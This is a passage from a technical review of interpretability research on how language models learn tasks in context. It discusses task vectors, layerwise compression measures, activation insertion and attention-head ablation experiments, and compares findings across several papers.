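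These results concern a different kind of compactness from the one in the two-phase account. TDNV groups hidden states by task and is lowest in the middle of the model. Xiong and colleagues grouped sentences by class within one task, averaged over each sentence's tokens instead of using the query position, and measured the last layer, which falls in the expression phase of that account. Their measurements are closer to those of Yang and colleagues, who also studied how separable hidden states are within classification tasks. Tight classes in the last layer are compatible with a late rise in TDNV, but they are not evidence that early layers compress the task.

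### A learner that stores averages

Xiong and colleagues also tested which learning method would best reproduce the models' answers. They gave six simple learners the same final-layer representations and the same sequence of labels. A prototype learner, which keeps only the average of each class and chooses the class whose average is closer to the new sentence, matched the models' answers best. It did better than a learner that compares the sentence with every stored example, one that copies the label of the nearest example, and three that update a linear boundary or keep track of uncertainty.

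In these tasks, the model's answers look more like the product of a summary than of matching the query to its nearest demonstration, the alternative from the start of the debate over task vectors. But a similar pattern of answers doesn't prove that the model computes class averages. Each of the six learners matched fewer than 80 per cent of the model's answers, and guessing would match about half, so even the best learner leaves much of the behaviour unexplained.

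Some of the linear learners were also more accurate than the language models, although they used the same hidden states. The final layer contained information about the correct labels that the models did not use.

### Good geometry with poor accuracy

*The Geometry of Prompting* (Kirsanov, Chou and colleagues, 2025) shows most clearly the gap between what the hidden states contain and what the model answers. In its experiments, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B classified sentences as expressing joy, sadness, fear, anger or surprise. With five demonstrations, accuracy ranged from below 10 per cent to about 60 per cent depending on which examples the prompt contained. Yet the capacity of the five emotion classes at the query position had nearly the same profile across the layers in the best and worst runs.

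Two further comparisons support this. When Kirsanov and colleagues consistently swapped the labels, for example by labelling joyful sentences "Anger", accuracy was low by either the new or the original labels, but capacity was about the same as with the normal labels. A prompt that listed the five emotions without any demonstrations gave better accuracy than a few demonstrations did, although the classes were less separable. In each case the hidden states distinguished the emotions, but the output layer did not turn this into the right word.

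Some of the effect of demonstrations on the hidden states doesn't depend on their labels. When Kirsanov and colleagues averaged the hidden states over the tokens of the test sentence, demonstrations made the emotions more separable in the early and middle layers. The improvement was nearly the same with correct labels, swapped labels and arbitrary letters, so similar sentences seem to have been enough to produce it.

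At the query position, the intended task mattered more, especially in later layers. Each sentence also had a topic and a purpose, so Kirsanov and colleagues could demonstrate one task and measure how well the classes separated for another. In early layers, more demonstrations improved the separation even for tasks not demonstrated in the prompt. In late layers, they reduced it for those tasks while improving it for the intended one. This fits a late phase that selects the information needed for the answer, as well as the proposal by Cho and colleagues that in-context learning removes irrelevant information. It fits less well with the idea that early layers have already reduced the prompt to a single task.

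Kirsanov and colleagues' results show that separable classes are not sufficient for accuracy, but are weaker evidence about the compactness that TDNV measures. Each run kept the demonstrations fixed and changed only the test sentence, so capacity describes the spread across sentences, not the spread across different demonstrations. A poor set of demonstrations might shift all the hidden states together, away from those a good set produces. TDNV would count this shift as within-task variance, even if the emotions remained just as separable. Researchers could check for such a shift by measuring how far each set moves the hidden states from the task mean, and whether the sets that move them furthest give the most wrong answers.

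## Interventions on hidden states and attention heads

Changing a demonstration changes every hidden state that depends on it, so experiments on prompts cannot isolate the state or component responsible for a different answer. In an intervention, a researcher keeps the prompt fixed, replaces one hidden state or sets the output of chosen attention heads to zero, and checks how this affects the answer.

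### Inserting a task vector

To measure task-vector accuracy, Jiang and colleagues repeated the copying experiment of Hendel and colleagues at every layer. For the next-letter task and the query c, the steps are:

1. Run the model on a set of demonstrations followed by a dummy query, such as m.
2. Save the hidden state at the final arrow after layer $\ell$. This is the task vector for that layer.
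3. Run the model on the zero-shot prompt "c →" and replace the arrow's hidden state after layer $\ell$ with the saved one.
4. Let the remaining layers run as usual and check whether the answer is d.

The first prompt ends in a dummy query because, if it ended in c, a late hidden state might already contain the answer d, and copying that state would transfer the answer instead of the task. After the insertion, the remaining layers can attend to c but not to any demonstrations, so they can get information about the task only from the inserted vector.

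To measure early-exit accuracy, Jiang and colleagues run an ordinary prompt with no insertion, apply the output classifier directly to the hidden state after each layer, and count the correct answers.

In DeepSeek-Coder-7B, task-vector accuracy rose over the compression phase and peaked near the most compressed layer, where early-exit accuracy began its rapid climb.

Some of this pattern follows from the procedure. Before the first layer, the vector at the arrow contains nothing about the task, so inserting it leaves accuracy at the zero-shot level. After the last layer, only the output classifier remains, so the model answers the dummy query regardless of the real one. If a task vector works at some depth, its accuracy must therefore rise and then fall. Early-exit accuracy must end at the model's ordinary accuracy. The informative findings are that the insertion works at all and that both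 curves turn close to the TDNV minimum.

The fall in task-vector accuracy has two possible causes. Late states may already contain the answer to the dummy query, or too few layers may remain to apply the task to the real query, c. The model's wrong answers could help distinguish these causes. If the model answers n, the letter after the dummy query m, the inserted state already held that answer. An unrelated answer would suggest that the remaining layers could not apply the task to c.

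### Choosing the layer by TDNV

Because the curves agree, Jiang and colleagues propose computing TDNV and choosing the layer with the lowest value, instead of testing task vectors from every layer on held-out queries. They describe this as needing "just one inference", because a single run of a prompt yields the hidden states of all the layers.

TDNV requires many prompts and several tasks. Five tasks with 100 prompts each take 500 runs of 15 demonstrations, or about 31,000 tokens if every letter, arrow and comma is one token. Searching directly by testing 30 layers on 50 queries takes 1,500 runs of two tokens each, or 3,000 tokens. Even including the extraction of the vectors, the direct search would probably take less compute for these tasks. The advantage of TDNV is that it doesn't require answers to held-out queries.

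TDNV also gives one minimum for a whole set of tasks, although the best layer may differ between tasks and may even depend on how the answers are worded. Yang and colleagues replaced "true", "maybe" and "false" with arbitrary symbols in a dataset about whether one statement follows from another. In Llama2-70B, the original labels became prominent in the hidden states at layer 24, but the symbols did not appear until layer 45. A fair test of the proposal would report, for each task, how much accuracy is lost by using the layer chosen by TDNV instead of the best layer.

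### Averaged task vectors

In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, an average of many task vectors worked better than individual ones. Its accuracy also peaked around the most compressed layer and improved with the number of demonstrations. The average could have failed, because no actual prompt produced it and the later layers, which are nonlinear, might have processed it badly.

The result supports treating the spread around the task mean as noise, as TDNV does. Averaging 100 independent vectors keeps the mean and reduces the variance around it by a factor of 100. If accuracy improves, the deviations were not helping the model.

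But the average covers different dummy queries as well as different demonstrations. A single vector may contain traces of the letter m, which could interfere when the model has to answer c. Some or all of the gain could come from averaging out these traces. Comparing averages over demonstrations alone, with the dummy query fixed, would show how much the variation between demonstrations matters.

The small alphabet is another difficulty because many prompts with 15 demonstrations may include the pair c → d. A task vector could then carry a partial list of pairs, and averaging over many prompts could fill in the gaps. Leaving the tested pair out of every prompt would rule this out.

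### How closely a vector matches a full prompt

Accuracy is a coarse way to compare an inserted vector with a full prompt. Suppose the full prompt gives "positive" a probability of 0.9 and the inserted vector gives it 0.6. Both produce the same answer, but the vector has reproduced only part of the demonstrations' effect. Kwon, Choi and Sohn (2026), in *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, measure this discrepancy as

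$$d = \mathbb{E}_x\Bigl[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(P_{\text{full}}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,P_{\text{vector}}(\cdot \mid x)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is zero if the two sets of label probabilities are identical. In the example, with "negative" as the only other label, it is about 0.23.

They applied the measure to four existing ways of extracting task vectors, including those of Hendel and colleagues and Todd and colleagues. The tests used four classification datasets, two models with seven to eight billion weights, and 20 random sets of 30 demonstrations. A smaller discrepancy consistently went with higher accuracy, and most of the correlations were stronger than −0.6. Inserted vectors therefore vary in how well they match a full prompt, and a closer match predicts a more useful vector.

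Kwon and colleagues then designed a vector to reduce the discrepancy. For a set of unlabelled queries, they compared the final hidden state with demonstrations, $h_{\text{full}}$, to the zero-shot state, $h_0$. They fitted a matrix $W$ that predicts the difference from the zero-shot state:

$$h_{\text{full}}(x) - h_0(x) \approx W h_0(x)$$

For a new query, the intervention adds $W h_0(x)$ to the zero-shot state after the last layer. This improved average accuracy by 9.2 per cent compared with existing task vectors across eight datasets and five models.

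The improvement suggests that in classification tasks a fixed vector misses part of the demonstrations' effect on the final state, because that effect depends on the query. It does not support the idea of one compact task vector, since $W h_0(x)$ is different for every query. It also isn't evidence about a state in the middle of the model, because no later layer processes $W h_0(x)$.

Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) provide better evidence on fixed vectors in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*. They built function vectors for six word tasks in Gemma-2-2B, a model with two billion weights. For each task, they added up vectors from ten chosen attention heads and inserted the sum into zero-shot prompts at one layer.

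They compared two ways of choosing the heads. The first, from Todd and colleagues, selects heads whose normal outputs help to restore the correct answer in prompts with corrupted labels. The second selects heads whose outputs depart furthest from what their average behaviour on ordinary text would predict. For each choice, they summed either the heads' average outputs or only the departures from the prediction. The table gives the accuracy of the better sum:

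| Task | Heads that restore the answer (%) | Heads that depart from average behaviour (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 82 | 79 |
| Country to capital | 91 | 1 |
| Past tense | 87 | 96 |
| Country to language | 40 | 40 |
| Country to currency | 38 | 0 |
| English to French | 10 | 38 |

With five ordinary demonstrations, the model answered at least 98 per cent of queries correctly on the first three tasks. A single vector nearly matched the full prompt on past tenses and capitals but fell about 16 percentage points short on antonyms. These figures slightly overstate the vector's performance because they use the best result, chosen after testing.

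The two methods shared only two or three heads per task. The heads that restored the answer were in layers 12 to 15, and the others were mostly in layers 6 to 9. So for antonyms and past tenses, two largely different groups of heads at different depths could each supply a working vector. This is evidence against the idea that the model must build its task representation in one place, although a vector that works when inserted may not resemble anything the model normally relies on.

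An inserted vector may also convey only part of the task. Adler and colleagues inserted a vector for the country-to-capital task into GPT-2 small, an older 12-layer model. The model output a capital city for all 120 test queries, but almost never the right one. The vector conveyed the type of answer but did not make the model look up the capital of the country in the query. In larger models, a vector that conveys only the type of answer could appear to encode the full rule, because the model can then retrieve the right capital itself.

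### Removing attention heads

Even if a vector worked exactly as well as the full prompt, that would show only that the vector is sufficient. To find out what the model relies on when given an ordinary prompt, researchers have to remove part of its computation.

Yang and colleagues removed two kinds of attention head from Llama2-70B, previous-token heads and induction heads. In the prompt "I don't like it. Answer: negative. I like it. Answer:", the model predicts the label from the final colon. At that position, a previous-token head attends to "Answer", the token just before the colon. An induction head attends to "negative", the token that followed the earlier colon, and copies information about it to the final position. In the standard explanation, previous-token heads add information about the preceding text to each label, and induction heads then retrieve the labels.

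To find previous-token heads, Yang and colleagues ran 50 queries without demonstrations and summed each head's attention from every token to the one before it. To find induction heads, they put eight demonstrations before each query and summed each head's attention from the final colon to the eight labels. They then zeroed the outputs of the top 10 per cent of heads of each kind. As a control, they removed the same number of heads, chosen at random from the rest.

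| Heads removed | Accuracy (%) | Main effect on hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.57 | – |
| Random heads | 79.13 | Negligible |
| Previous-token heads | 33.11 | Much lower separability |
| Induction heads | 2.50 | Much lower alignment |

Removing the previous-token heads sharply reduced separability and the gap between the label means along the output layer's direction, but barely changed other measures of alignment. Removing the induction heads left separability largely intact but made every measure of alignment collapse.

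Without induction heads, the model loses nearly all its accuracy, much as it does without demonstrations. This is expected because Yang and colleagues selected the heads that attend most to the demonstrated labels. Their definition includes any head that attends to labels from the final position, whether or not it matches patterns in the text. The experiment therefore shows that the model needs access to the labels, but not whether the heads copy a label directly into the answer or help build a compact summary of the task.

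Another experiment at least partly supports the second use. Yang and colleagues averaged each induction head's output over 50 prompts and inserted the sum of these averages into zero-shot prompts at layer 30. Accuracy rose substantially on queries outside those 50. Because the prompts had different answers, the inserted vector probably contains a mixture of all the labels and cannot supply the right one for each new query. The mixture would still indicate which words count as answers, much as GPT-2's vector indicated that the answer should be a capital.

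Previous-token heads also matter outside in-context learning. When Yang and colleagues removed them from zero-shot runs, separability and alignment both fell, whereas removing induction heads had practically no effect. Previous-token heads, which occur in early layers, seem to be necessary for reading the query at all, so their importance is weak evidence that early layers compress the demonstrations.

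The relative importance of previous-token heads and induction heads changed when the correct label was missing from the prompt. Yang and colleagues tested this with 180 names of famous people in six professions, giving each query four demonstrations with other professions. Removing previous-token heads lowered accuracy more than removing induction heads did. The model can't copy a label that is not there, so it depends more on its processing of the name and its stored knowledge. The results suggest that how much a model uses the demonstrations directly depends on whether they contain the answer.

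### Keeping ten directions

In the later layers, hidden states line up with the output layer and lose unrelated content. Yang and colleagues tested whether they could speed up this process by removing content themselves. At each layer, they collected the hidden states for all queries in a dataset and subtracted the mean. They then kept only the ten directions in which the states varied most, added the mean back, and applied the output classifier.

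This rank-10 denoising raised early-exit accuracy by more than 10 per cent in some layers, especially just after alignment began to improve. The hidden states already contained the information needed for the answer, but variation in other directions obscured it. The gains were larger for single-sentence classification than for judging whether one statement follows from another, perhaps because the latter requires a more complicated comparison.

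Tasks with more labels can require more directions in the hidden states. The centres of two groups differ along one line, while the centres of six groups can span up to five dimensions. Consistent with this, keeping a single direction sometimes improved accuracy on two-label tasks, but keeping one or two directions lowered accuracy at every layer on a six-label task.

Denoising pools the hidden states of many queries, which a model processing a single prompt cannot do. The experiment therefore shows that the states contain removable noise, but not how the model removes it.

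### Selecting information from the query

Cho and colleagues argue that demonstrations work mainly by filtering out information that belongs to an unintended task. A zero-shot query is ambiguous. Given a person's name and the word "label", for example, a model might answer with the person's occupation when the intended answer was their sex.

They first removed information artificially. At the last token of a zero-shot prompt, they replaced the hidden state $h$ after one layer with

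$$h' = W_{\text{dec}} W_{\text{enc}}\, h$$

The matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ reduces the hidden state to a few numbers, and $W_{\text{dec}}$ turns those numbers back into a vector of the original length. In Llama 3.2-1B, $W_{\text{enc}}$ reduces 2,048 entries to as few as two. Cho and colleagues also stopped the last token from attending to earlier tokens after this point. They trained only the two matrices, using 2,048 queries with correct answers.

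Although the filter could pass information through only a few directions, it greatly improved accuracy on film reviews, which was 4.5 per cent without it. Zero-shot states therefore contain enough information for the task in a small number of directions.

The filter removes information, but $W_{\text{dec}}$ can also move what remains into any direction, including those that the output layer uses for the labels. Cho and colleagues trained the filter to answer "positive" or "negative", then retrained it to answer "A" or "B". Retraining only $W_{\text{dec}}$ gave an accuracy of 84 per cent, almost as high as the 88 per cent from retraining both parts, while retraining only $W_{\text{enc}}$ gave zero. The filter therefore had to express the information in the right words as well as select it.

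### Denoising heads

To see whether demonstrations have a similar effect, Cho and colleagues tracked two quantities in ordinary prompts. Eccentricity is the share of the hidden states' variance along their main direction, so it rises as the states concentrate in one direction. Covariance flux is the variance after applying the trained filter divided by the variance before. A rise in covariance flux suggests that the concentration favours task-relevant information.

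In the later layers, both quantities generally increased with the number of demonstrations. For film reviews, eccentricity first fell and then reached about 60 per cent, while covariance flux rose and levelled off at about the same point as accuracy. Over six datasets, written instructions telling Llama 3.2-1B what to do and which labels to use raised average accuracy from 1 to 24 per cent but hardly changed either quantity. A model can therefore improve at a task without this kind of removal.

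To find the attention heads responsible, Cho and colleagues then disabled each head in turn and recalculated the covariance flux. They called a head a denoising head if disabling it clearly lowered the flux. The table gives average accuracy on six datasets with eight demonstrations. "Unseen" means that no demonstration had the correct label for the query.

| Model | Demonstrations | Intact (%) | Without denoising heads (%) | Without random heads (%) |
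|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-1B | Random | 71.0 | 55.0 | 67.3 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | Unseen | 14.5 | 1.1 | 10.7 |
| Llama 3-8B | Random | 77.6 | 72.1 | 76.4 |
| Llama 3-8B | Unseen | 21.7 | 7.5 | 18.9 |
| Qwen 2.5-3B | Random | 74.0 | 68.4 | 74.3 |
| Qwen 2.5-3B | Unseen | 23.5 | 11.6 | 26.8 |
| Qwen 2.5-3B Instruct | Random | 77.2 | 75.6 | 77.3 |
| Qwen 2.5-3B Instruct | Unseen | 48.7 | 37.5 | 46.3 |

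The denoising heads mattered most when induction heads had no correct label to copy, and the two groups rarely overlapped. Cho and colleagues searched only some of the layers in the three larger models, so the smaller effects in those models may be partly due to heads they missed.

Accuracy falls from 14.5 to 1.1 per cent on average, but the size of the fall varies widely between datasets. In Llama 3.2-1B, one dataset of film reviews accounts for about half of the original 14.5 per cent, and accuracy on it drops from 44.9 to 1.3 per cent. On two of the other datasets, accuracy was already below 1 per cent, so it could hardly fall further.

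The test is also slightly circular. Covariance flux depends on a filter that Cho and colleagues trained with correct answers, so a head that raises it is likely to carry information about the answer. Disabling such heads should lower accuracy whether they remove irrelevant information or add relevant information. Cho and colleagues examined one head in detail and found that it attended to sentiment words in the query. This head seems to add a second copy of the useful content, which makes everything else a smaller share of the total.

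### Compression and selection together

Information removal is a more plausible alternative to the usual description of the expression phase than to compression. In Cho and colleagues' experiments, it appears mainly in the middle and later layers and reduces variation between queries, whereas the early fall in TDNV concerns variation between sets of demonstrations. A model could first infer the task from the demonstrations and then use it to select information from the query.

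Selection seems to require some earlier representation of the task. The denoising head that attended to sentiment words barely attended to the demonstrations. To select sentiment rather than, say, the film's subject, it needed a criterion, which it could only have gotten from the hidden state at the final token. Cho and colleagues suggest that the head extracts the criterion from there. If so, the demonstrations must have influenced that state in earlier layers, as the two-phase account predicts.

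Selection cannot explain every task. When each input has its own output, as with countries and capitals, the model has to preserve which country the query names. Cho and colleagues found that no filter improved on the zero-shot result for capitals, although one did for people's professions, where many names share an answer. All five letter tasks are also one-to-one, so their U-shaped TDNV curve must have some other explanation, even if removal describes the late layers well in classification.

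### From the demonstrations to the query position

A head in layer 6 of Llama 3.2-1B may show how information about the task reaches the final token. Cho and colleagues found that disabling it greatly lowered accuracy. At the final colon of a prompt, the head attended almost only to the earlier colons, each just before a demonstrated label. Like the inner arrows in the letter prompts, each earlier colon may already hold a task vector based on the demonstrations before it. The head appears to combine these vectors at the final token, three layers before the head that selects sentiment words. This is one pair of heads in a small model, and the attention pattern doesn't prove what the first head transfers.

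Other researchers have proposed similar two-stage accounts. *Label Words Are Anchors* (2023), the source of the saliency formula that Jiang and colleagues use, proposed that shallow layers collect information from the demonstrations at the label words and that deeper layers read it from there. In 2025 Bakalova and colleagues proposed a "contextualize-then-aggregate" circuit for Gemma-2-2B. According to Adler and colleagues' summary, early layers add contextual information to the tokens of each example, and later layers combine the examples into a representation of the task.

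Both proposals support a division between early and late processing, but they place the early work at the demonstrations. In their account, this work enriches each example's hidden states, for instance with information about neighbouring examples, and the model reduces the examples to one representation only when it combines them. If so, TDNV falls at the query position mainly because the combined results arrive there.

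Adler and colleagues study the same division by measuring how predictable each head is. They calculated each head's average attention from one kind of token to another in ordinary text, and used these averages to predict its output. When they replaced every head's output in Gemma-2-2B with its prediction, the loss rose by 18.0 on prompts with five demonstrations but by only 2.4 on ordinary text. In-context learning evidently depends on attention that responds to the particular prompt.

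They then ranked the 144 heads of GPT-2 small by how far their average outputs departed from the predictions. Three induction heads were in the top 20, while several previous-token heads were near the bottom. Adler and colleagues suggest this is because a model has to process the demonstrations before the query arrives, so the first stage follows the same local rule everywhere, and only the second stage has to find what is relevant to a particular query.

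This "write-then-read" hypothesis agrees with the circuit proposed for Gemma but does not independently confirm it. The ranking comes from a different and much smaller model, and it orders heads by predictability, which need not match the order in which they act. The top 20 also include five heads that mainly transfer information about position, so an unpredictable output alone does not show that a head retrieves anything from the demonstrations.

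## Training experiments and the origin of the two phases

To find out when the U-shaped curve appears during training, Jiang and colleagues computed TDNV for Amber-6.7B, a language model whose developers published checkpoints (copies of the weights saved along the way). With random initial weights, TDNV was flat across the layers. As training went on, the curve became U-shaped and then deepened.

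Training must therefore produce the pattern. But Amber was learning the alphabet, spelling and everything else in its training text over the same period, so the checkpoints don't show what caused the change. They also don't show whether the curve deepened before, while or after the model learned to do the letter tasks. The order matters because clustering would not be enough for in-context learning if distinct task clusters formed long before accuracy improved, and would not be necessary if they formed long afterwards.

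### Encoding and decoding in a small model

Han and colleagues tracked hidden states and performance together in a 12-layer transformer that they trained from scratch. Each prompt contained up to 20 examples of a linear function,

$$y = w^\top x + \varepsilon$$

where $x$ is a list of 16 random numbers, $w$ is a list of 16 weights and $\varepsilon$ is a little noise. Only four of the weights were non-zero. They occupied one of four non-overlapping sets of positions, which Han and colleagues call bases, and nothing in the prompt named the basis. A model that works out the basis has four unknown weights left and needs about four examples to find them. Otherwise it may need as many as 16. The way the error falls with each example therefore indicates which method the model is using.

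In the main run, the error for one basis dropped abruptly around epoch 10, while the error for the other three fell in two smaller steps, around epochs 10 and 40. The hidden states in layer 5 changed at the same times. At first the states for the four bases overlapped, and the model's errors resembled those of a 16-dimensional method. Then the states for one basis formed a separate cluster, and the model began to use a four-dimensional method. Once all four bases had separate clusters, the model reached the best possible four-dimensional solution.

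Han and colleagues also replaced the layer-5 state with the average state for a chosen basis. While three bases still shared a cluster, swapping one of them for another barely changed the error, but swapping between clusters raised it sharply. At the end of training, every swap to a wrong basis raised the error. The later layers had learned to apply a different method to each cluster.

Han and colleagues conclude that encoding a task and decoding it depend on each other. This makes sense, because separate clusters reduce the error only once later layers treat them differently, and later layers can do that only once the hidden states differ. The finding that the error falls at different times for different bases is less reliable, because in one of three repeat runs it fell for every basis at once.

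A variation with eight bases shows that the model can divide tasks differently than the experimenter does. The bases formed two groups of four, with overlaps only inside each group. The model separated the groups but not the bases within them. TDNV computed over all eight bases would be high for many pairs, even though the model had learned a useful distinction between the groups.

Han and colleagues describe their mixture of regression families inconsistently, which weakens it as an apparent example of good performance without distinct task states. The main text reports heavy overlap for a mixture of linear, sparse linear, leaky ReLU (a bent line) and quadratic functions. The appendix cites the same figure as evidence of clear clusters, but for linear, cubic and sinusoidal functions. One figure cannot show both results, though both could be correct, since the second mixture may require different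 algorithms.

### Task decodability in pretrained models

For pretrained models, Han and colleagues used two groups of six tasks. In one, the model reads a newspaper sentence and gives its first noun, adjective, verb, adverb, preposition or pronoun. In the other, it combines two five-digit binary numbers using AND, NAND, OR, NOR, XOR or XNOR. The inputs look alike within each group, so the model has to infer the task from the input-output pairs. As a control, they used prompts with random answers.

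Their measure of encoding, task decodability, uses the hidden state just before the answer in each of 100 prompts per task. They predict each state's task by majority vote among the ten nearest other states, and the score is the share of correct predictions. Unlike TDNV, the score can be high even when a task's states form several separate clusters, but it cannot show further compression once every prediction is correct.

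In Llama 3.1 8B, the score peaked at layer 15 of 32 for parts of speech and at layer 13 for binary numbers, close to where one would expect the lowest TDNV. The score also rose with the number of demonstrations. Nouns, pronouns, AND and OR formed clear clusters, while adjectives, prepositions, XOR and XNOR overlapped with the random control.

Within a single model, tasks with higher decodability generally had higher accuracy, a comparison the Pythia results lacked. Inserting a task's average state raised accuracy by up to about 14 per cent for well-separated tasks but by only about 2 per cent for overlapping ones. Han and colleagues found the same relationship between decodability and accuracy in Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion weights and in Llama 3.1 70B. They also report it for a state-space model with eight billion weights, which they call Mamba in one place and Mamba-2 in another.

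Familiarity could still explain much of the correlation. AND and OR are more common in text than XNOR, so a model may be better at both recognizing and computing them, even if neither ability depends on the other.

In checkpoints of OLMo-7B from 1,000 to 500,000 training steps, decodability and accuracy again rose together, but gradually, without the abrupt drops in error seen in the small model. Han and colleagues attribute the gradual change to the many tasks a language model learns at once. Averaging over tasks could also hide abrupt changes in individual ones.

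### Fine-tuning early or late layers

If early layers encode the task, training them further should improve in-context learning more than training the late ones. Han and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B by fine-tuning either the first ten or the last ten layers on each group of tasks. For comparison, they also tested the original model with the task named in the prompt. All the tests used four demonstrations.

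| Condition | Parts of speech: decodability | Parts of speech: accuracy (%) | Binary numbers: decodability | Binary numbers: accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.68 | 25.5 | 0.43 | 26.2 |
| First ten layers fine-tuned | 0.95 | 69.4 | 0.85 | 90.2 |
| Last ten layers fine-tuned | 0.68 | 33.9 | 0.43 | 66.3 |
| Task named in the prompt | 0.97 | 34.4 | 0.90 | 57.2 |

Fine-tuning the early layers gave higher accuracy in both groups, by 35.5 and 23.9 percentage points. This result fits the two-phase account, but changing the first ten layers also changes the input to the other 22. Some of the gain could come from better processing of the query, such as recognizing which words are adjectives, rather than from better inference of the task.

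Decodability had to stay the same after late fine-tuning, because Han and colleagues measured it at layers 13 and 15, before the layers they had changed.

The late layers' accuracy on binary numbers is harder to reconcile with a strict division of labour. At layer 13, the nearest-neighbour method identified the operator for only 43 per cent of prompts, yet accuracy reached 66 per cent. Wrong operators that happen to give the right answer can explain at most part of this gap. The most similar pairs, such as OR and XOR, give the same five-digit answer to a random problem about 24 per cent of the time, so even if every mistake involved such a pair, accuracy would be only about 57 per cent. Either the hidden state contains information about the operator that the nearest-neighbour method misses, or the last ten layers learned to infer the operator directly from the demonstrations.

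Naming the part of speech in the prompt raised decodability far more than it raised accuracy, another sign that a clearly encoded task does not guarantee a correct answer. Han and colleagues warn that the extra words in these prompts may inflate decodability. For binary numbers, decodability was already high in the first layers.

### In-context learning without a local task vector

*Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* describes small models that learned in context even though researchers could not find a strong task vector at any one layer. In a three-layer transformer trained on linear functions, inserting a hidden state gave a mean squared error of about 0.25, which was better than the roughly 1.2 for random predictions but worse than the error with the full prompt. The result also depended on the format, and the researchers found no sign of task encoding when a marker separated each input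 from its output, as in the experiments of Hendel and colleagues.

As the researchers added layers, the task information spread out. In eight-layer models, inserting a hidden state gave almost random predictions, although the models still did well with ordinary prompts. This is evidence that training for in-context learning need not produce the kind of task vector found in pretrained models. But the researchers looked for a vector they could copy from one token at one layer, so their result does not rule out a summary distributed over several tokens or layers.

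The researchers then changed the training objective to require one:

$$\text{total loss} = \text{loss on the full prompt} + \text{loss on a zero-shot query with the inserted state}$$

Inserting the state at a middle or late layer worked almost as well as giving the full prompt. Accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed about the same. On unfamiliar prompts, such as ones where the rule changed partway through, the models did as well as before or better. A bottleneck may therefore make in-context learning more robust, but the models did not need one to perform well on the tasks they were trained on.

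### Four phases on Markov chains

The amount of variety in the training data can determine whether a model forms a task vector. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences from Markov chains with ten states, each chain with its own table of probabilities. They varied the number of chains in the training data and compared the model's predictions with four strategies:

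| Strategy | Evidence in the sequence | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| One-point generalization | How often each state occurs | Uses these frequencies directly |
| Two-point generalization | Which states follow which | Uses what usually followed the current state |
| One-point memorization | How often each state occurs | Recognizes a training chain and recalls its table |
| Two-point memorization | Which states follow which | Recognizes a training chain and recalls its table |

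Every model began with one-point generalization. With fewer than about 94 chains, it moved on to one-point memorization and then two-point memorization. With more chains, it switched abruptly to two-point generalization, but if the number of chains was below a second threshold, it eventually memorized them instead. Gibson and colleagues estimate by extrapolation that this second threshold is about 7,000 chains.

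To identify the circuit behind each strategy, they replaced the signals between parts of the model with averages and measured the effect on its predictions. The circuit for two-point memorization resembles the two-phase account in miniature. The first layer turns each pair of neighbouring states into a vector $\lambda$, the second layer's attention averages these vectors, and its feed-forward network $\psi$ combines the average with the current state $s_n$:

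$$\varphi = \text{average of } \lambda(a, b) \text{ over all neighbouring pairs } (a, b), \qquad \text{prediction} = \psi(s_n, \varphi)$$

The average $\varphi$ is a task vector. When Gibson and colleagues moved it from a sequence of chain B into a sequence of chain A, the model predicted according to B's table. One-point memorization also passed this test.

Two-point generalization instead uses an induction head that averages the states that followed earlier occurrences of the current state. At the query position, the model retrieves only the part of the chain that applies to the current state, rather than summarizing the whole chain. This is closer to the nearest-neighbour alternative to task vectors than to compression.

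TDNV with a fixed query might not distinguish the two circuits. Suppose every sequence ends in state 3. An induction head estimates what follows state 3, and these estimates will be similar across long sequences from the same chain. The final hidden states would then form one cluster per chain, just as they would with a task vector. Low TDNV should therefore be supplemented with a test that inserts the hidden state into a sequence with a different query, such as state 7, where an estimate of what follows state 3 would not help.

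Gibson and colleagues attribute the lower threshold to how quickly the model learns the induction head relative to the memorization circuit. Slowing the learning of the induction head roughly doubled the threshold, and speeding up memorization by telling the model which chain it was seeing raised it tenfold. The upper threshold seems to reflect limited capacity. In a simplified version of the memorization circuit, removing one hidden layer from the part that decodes the task vector lowered this threshold about tenfold, while the depth of the encoding part made little difference.

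A task vector can also support generalization to new chains. In the simplified model, this required varied training data and a vector with at least about 100 entries, enough to hold the full table of probabilities. The absence of a task vector during two-point generalization therefore results from training and architecture, not from a limit of task vectors themselves.

### Familiar and unfamiliar tasks in one model

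Memorization and generalization can also coexist. In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, three major tasks supplied 90 per cent of the training sequences, and a varying number of minor tasks supplied the rest. The tasks were the same biased dice, linear functions and Markov chains used in the variance measurements on small transformers.

For familiar tasks, the hidden state was approximately

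$$h \approx \mu + \sum_k \beta_k\, \theta_k + \nu_{\text{token}}$$

where $\theta_k$ is the vector for task $k$ and the coefficients $\beta_k$ are never negative and add up to 1. With three tasks, the possible mixtures form a triangle with a task at each corner. As the sequence grew longer, the coefficients closely followed the probability of each task given the evidence so far. Setting the coefficients to chosen values moved the model's predictions towards the corresponding mixture.

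With enough minor tasks, models also learned to handle tasks absent from training. The hidden states for these tasks lay almost at right angles to the directions that separate the major tasks. The researchers then removed each set of directions from the middle layers and measured how much of the benefit of the context was lost:

| Experiment | Task directions removed: familiar / new tasks (%) | Other directions removed: familiar / new tasks (%) |
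|---|---|---|
| Die | 211.1 / 12.1 | 4.0 / 95.8 |
| Markov chain | 132.0 / 13.1 | 2.1 / 99.6 |
| Linear function | 83.6 / −1.0 | 3.0 / 85.4 |

Values above 100 mean the model did worse than if it had learned nothing from the context. Removing random directions had an effect of only 2 to 3 per cent. The two modes therefore depend on different parts of the hidden state.

New tasks still have a kind of compact state. The directions they depend on encode statistics of the context, such as how often one token follows another. This state summarizes evidence, whereas the state for a familiar task selects from what the model already knows. TDNV would be low for either kind of state if long sequences from the same task gave similar values. Because "next letter" and "uppercase" are surely familiar to a pretrained model, the published curves probably describe the selection of known tasks. An arbitrary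 substitution of letters would test how the model handles new ones.

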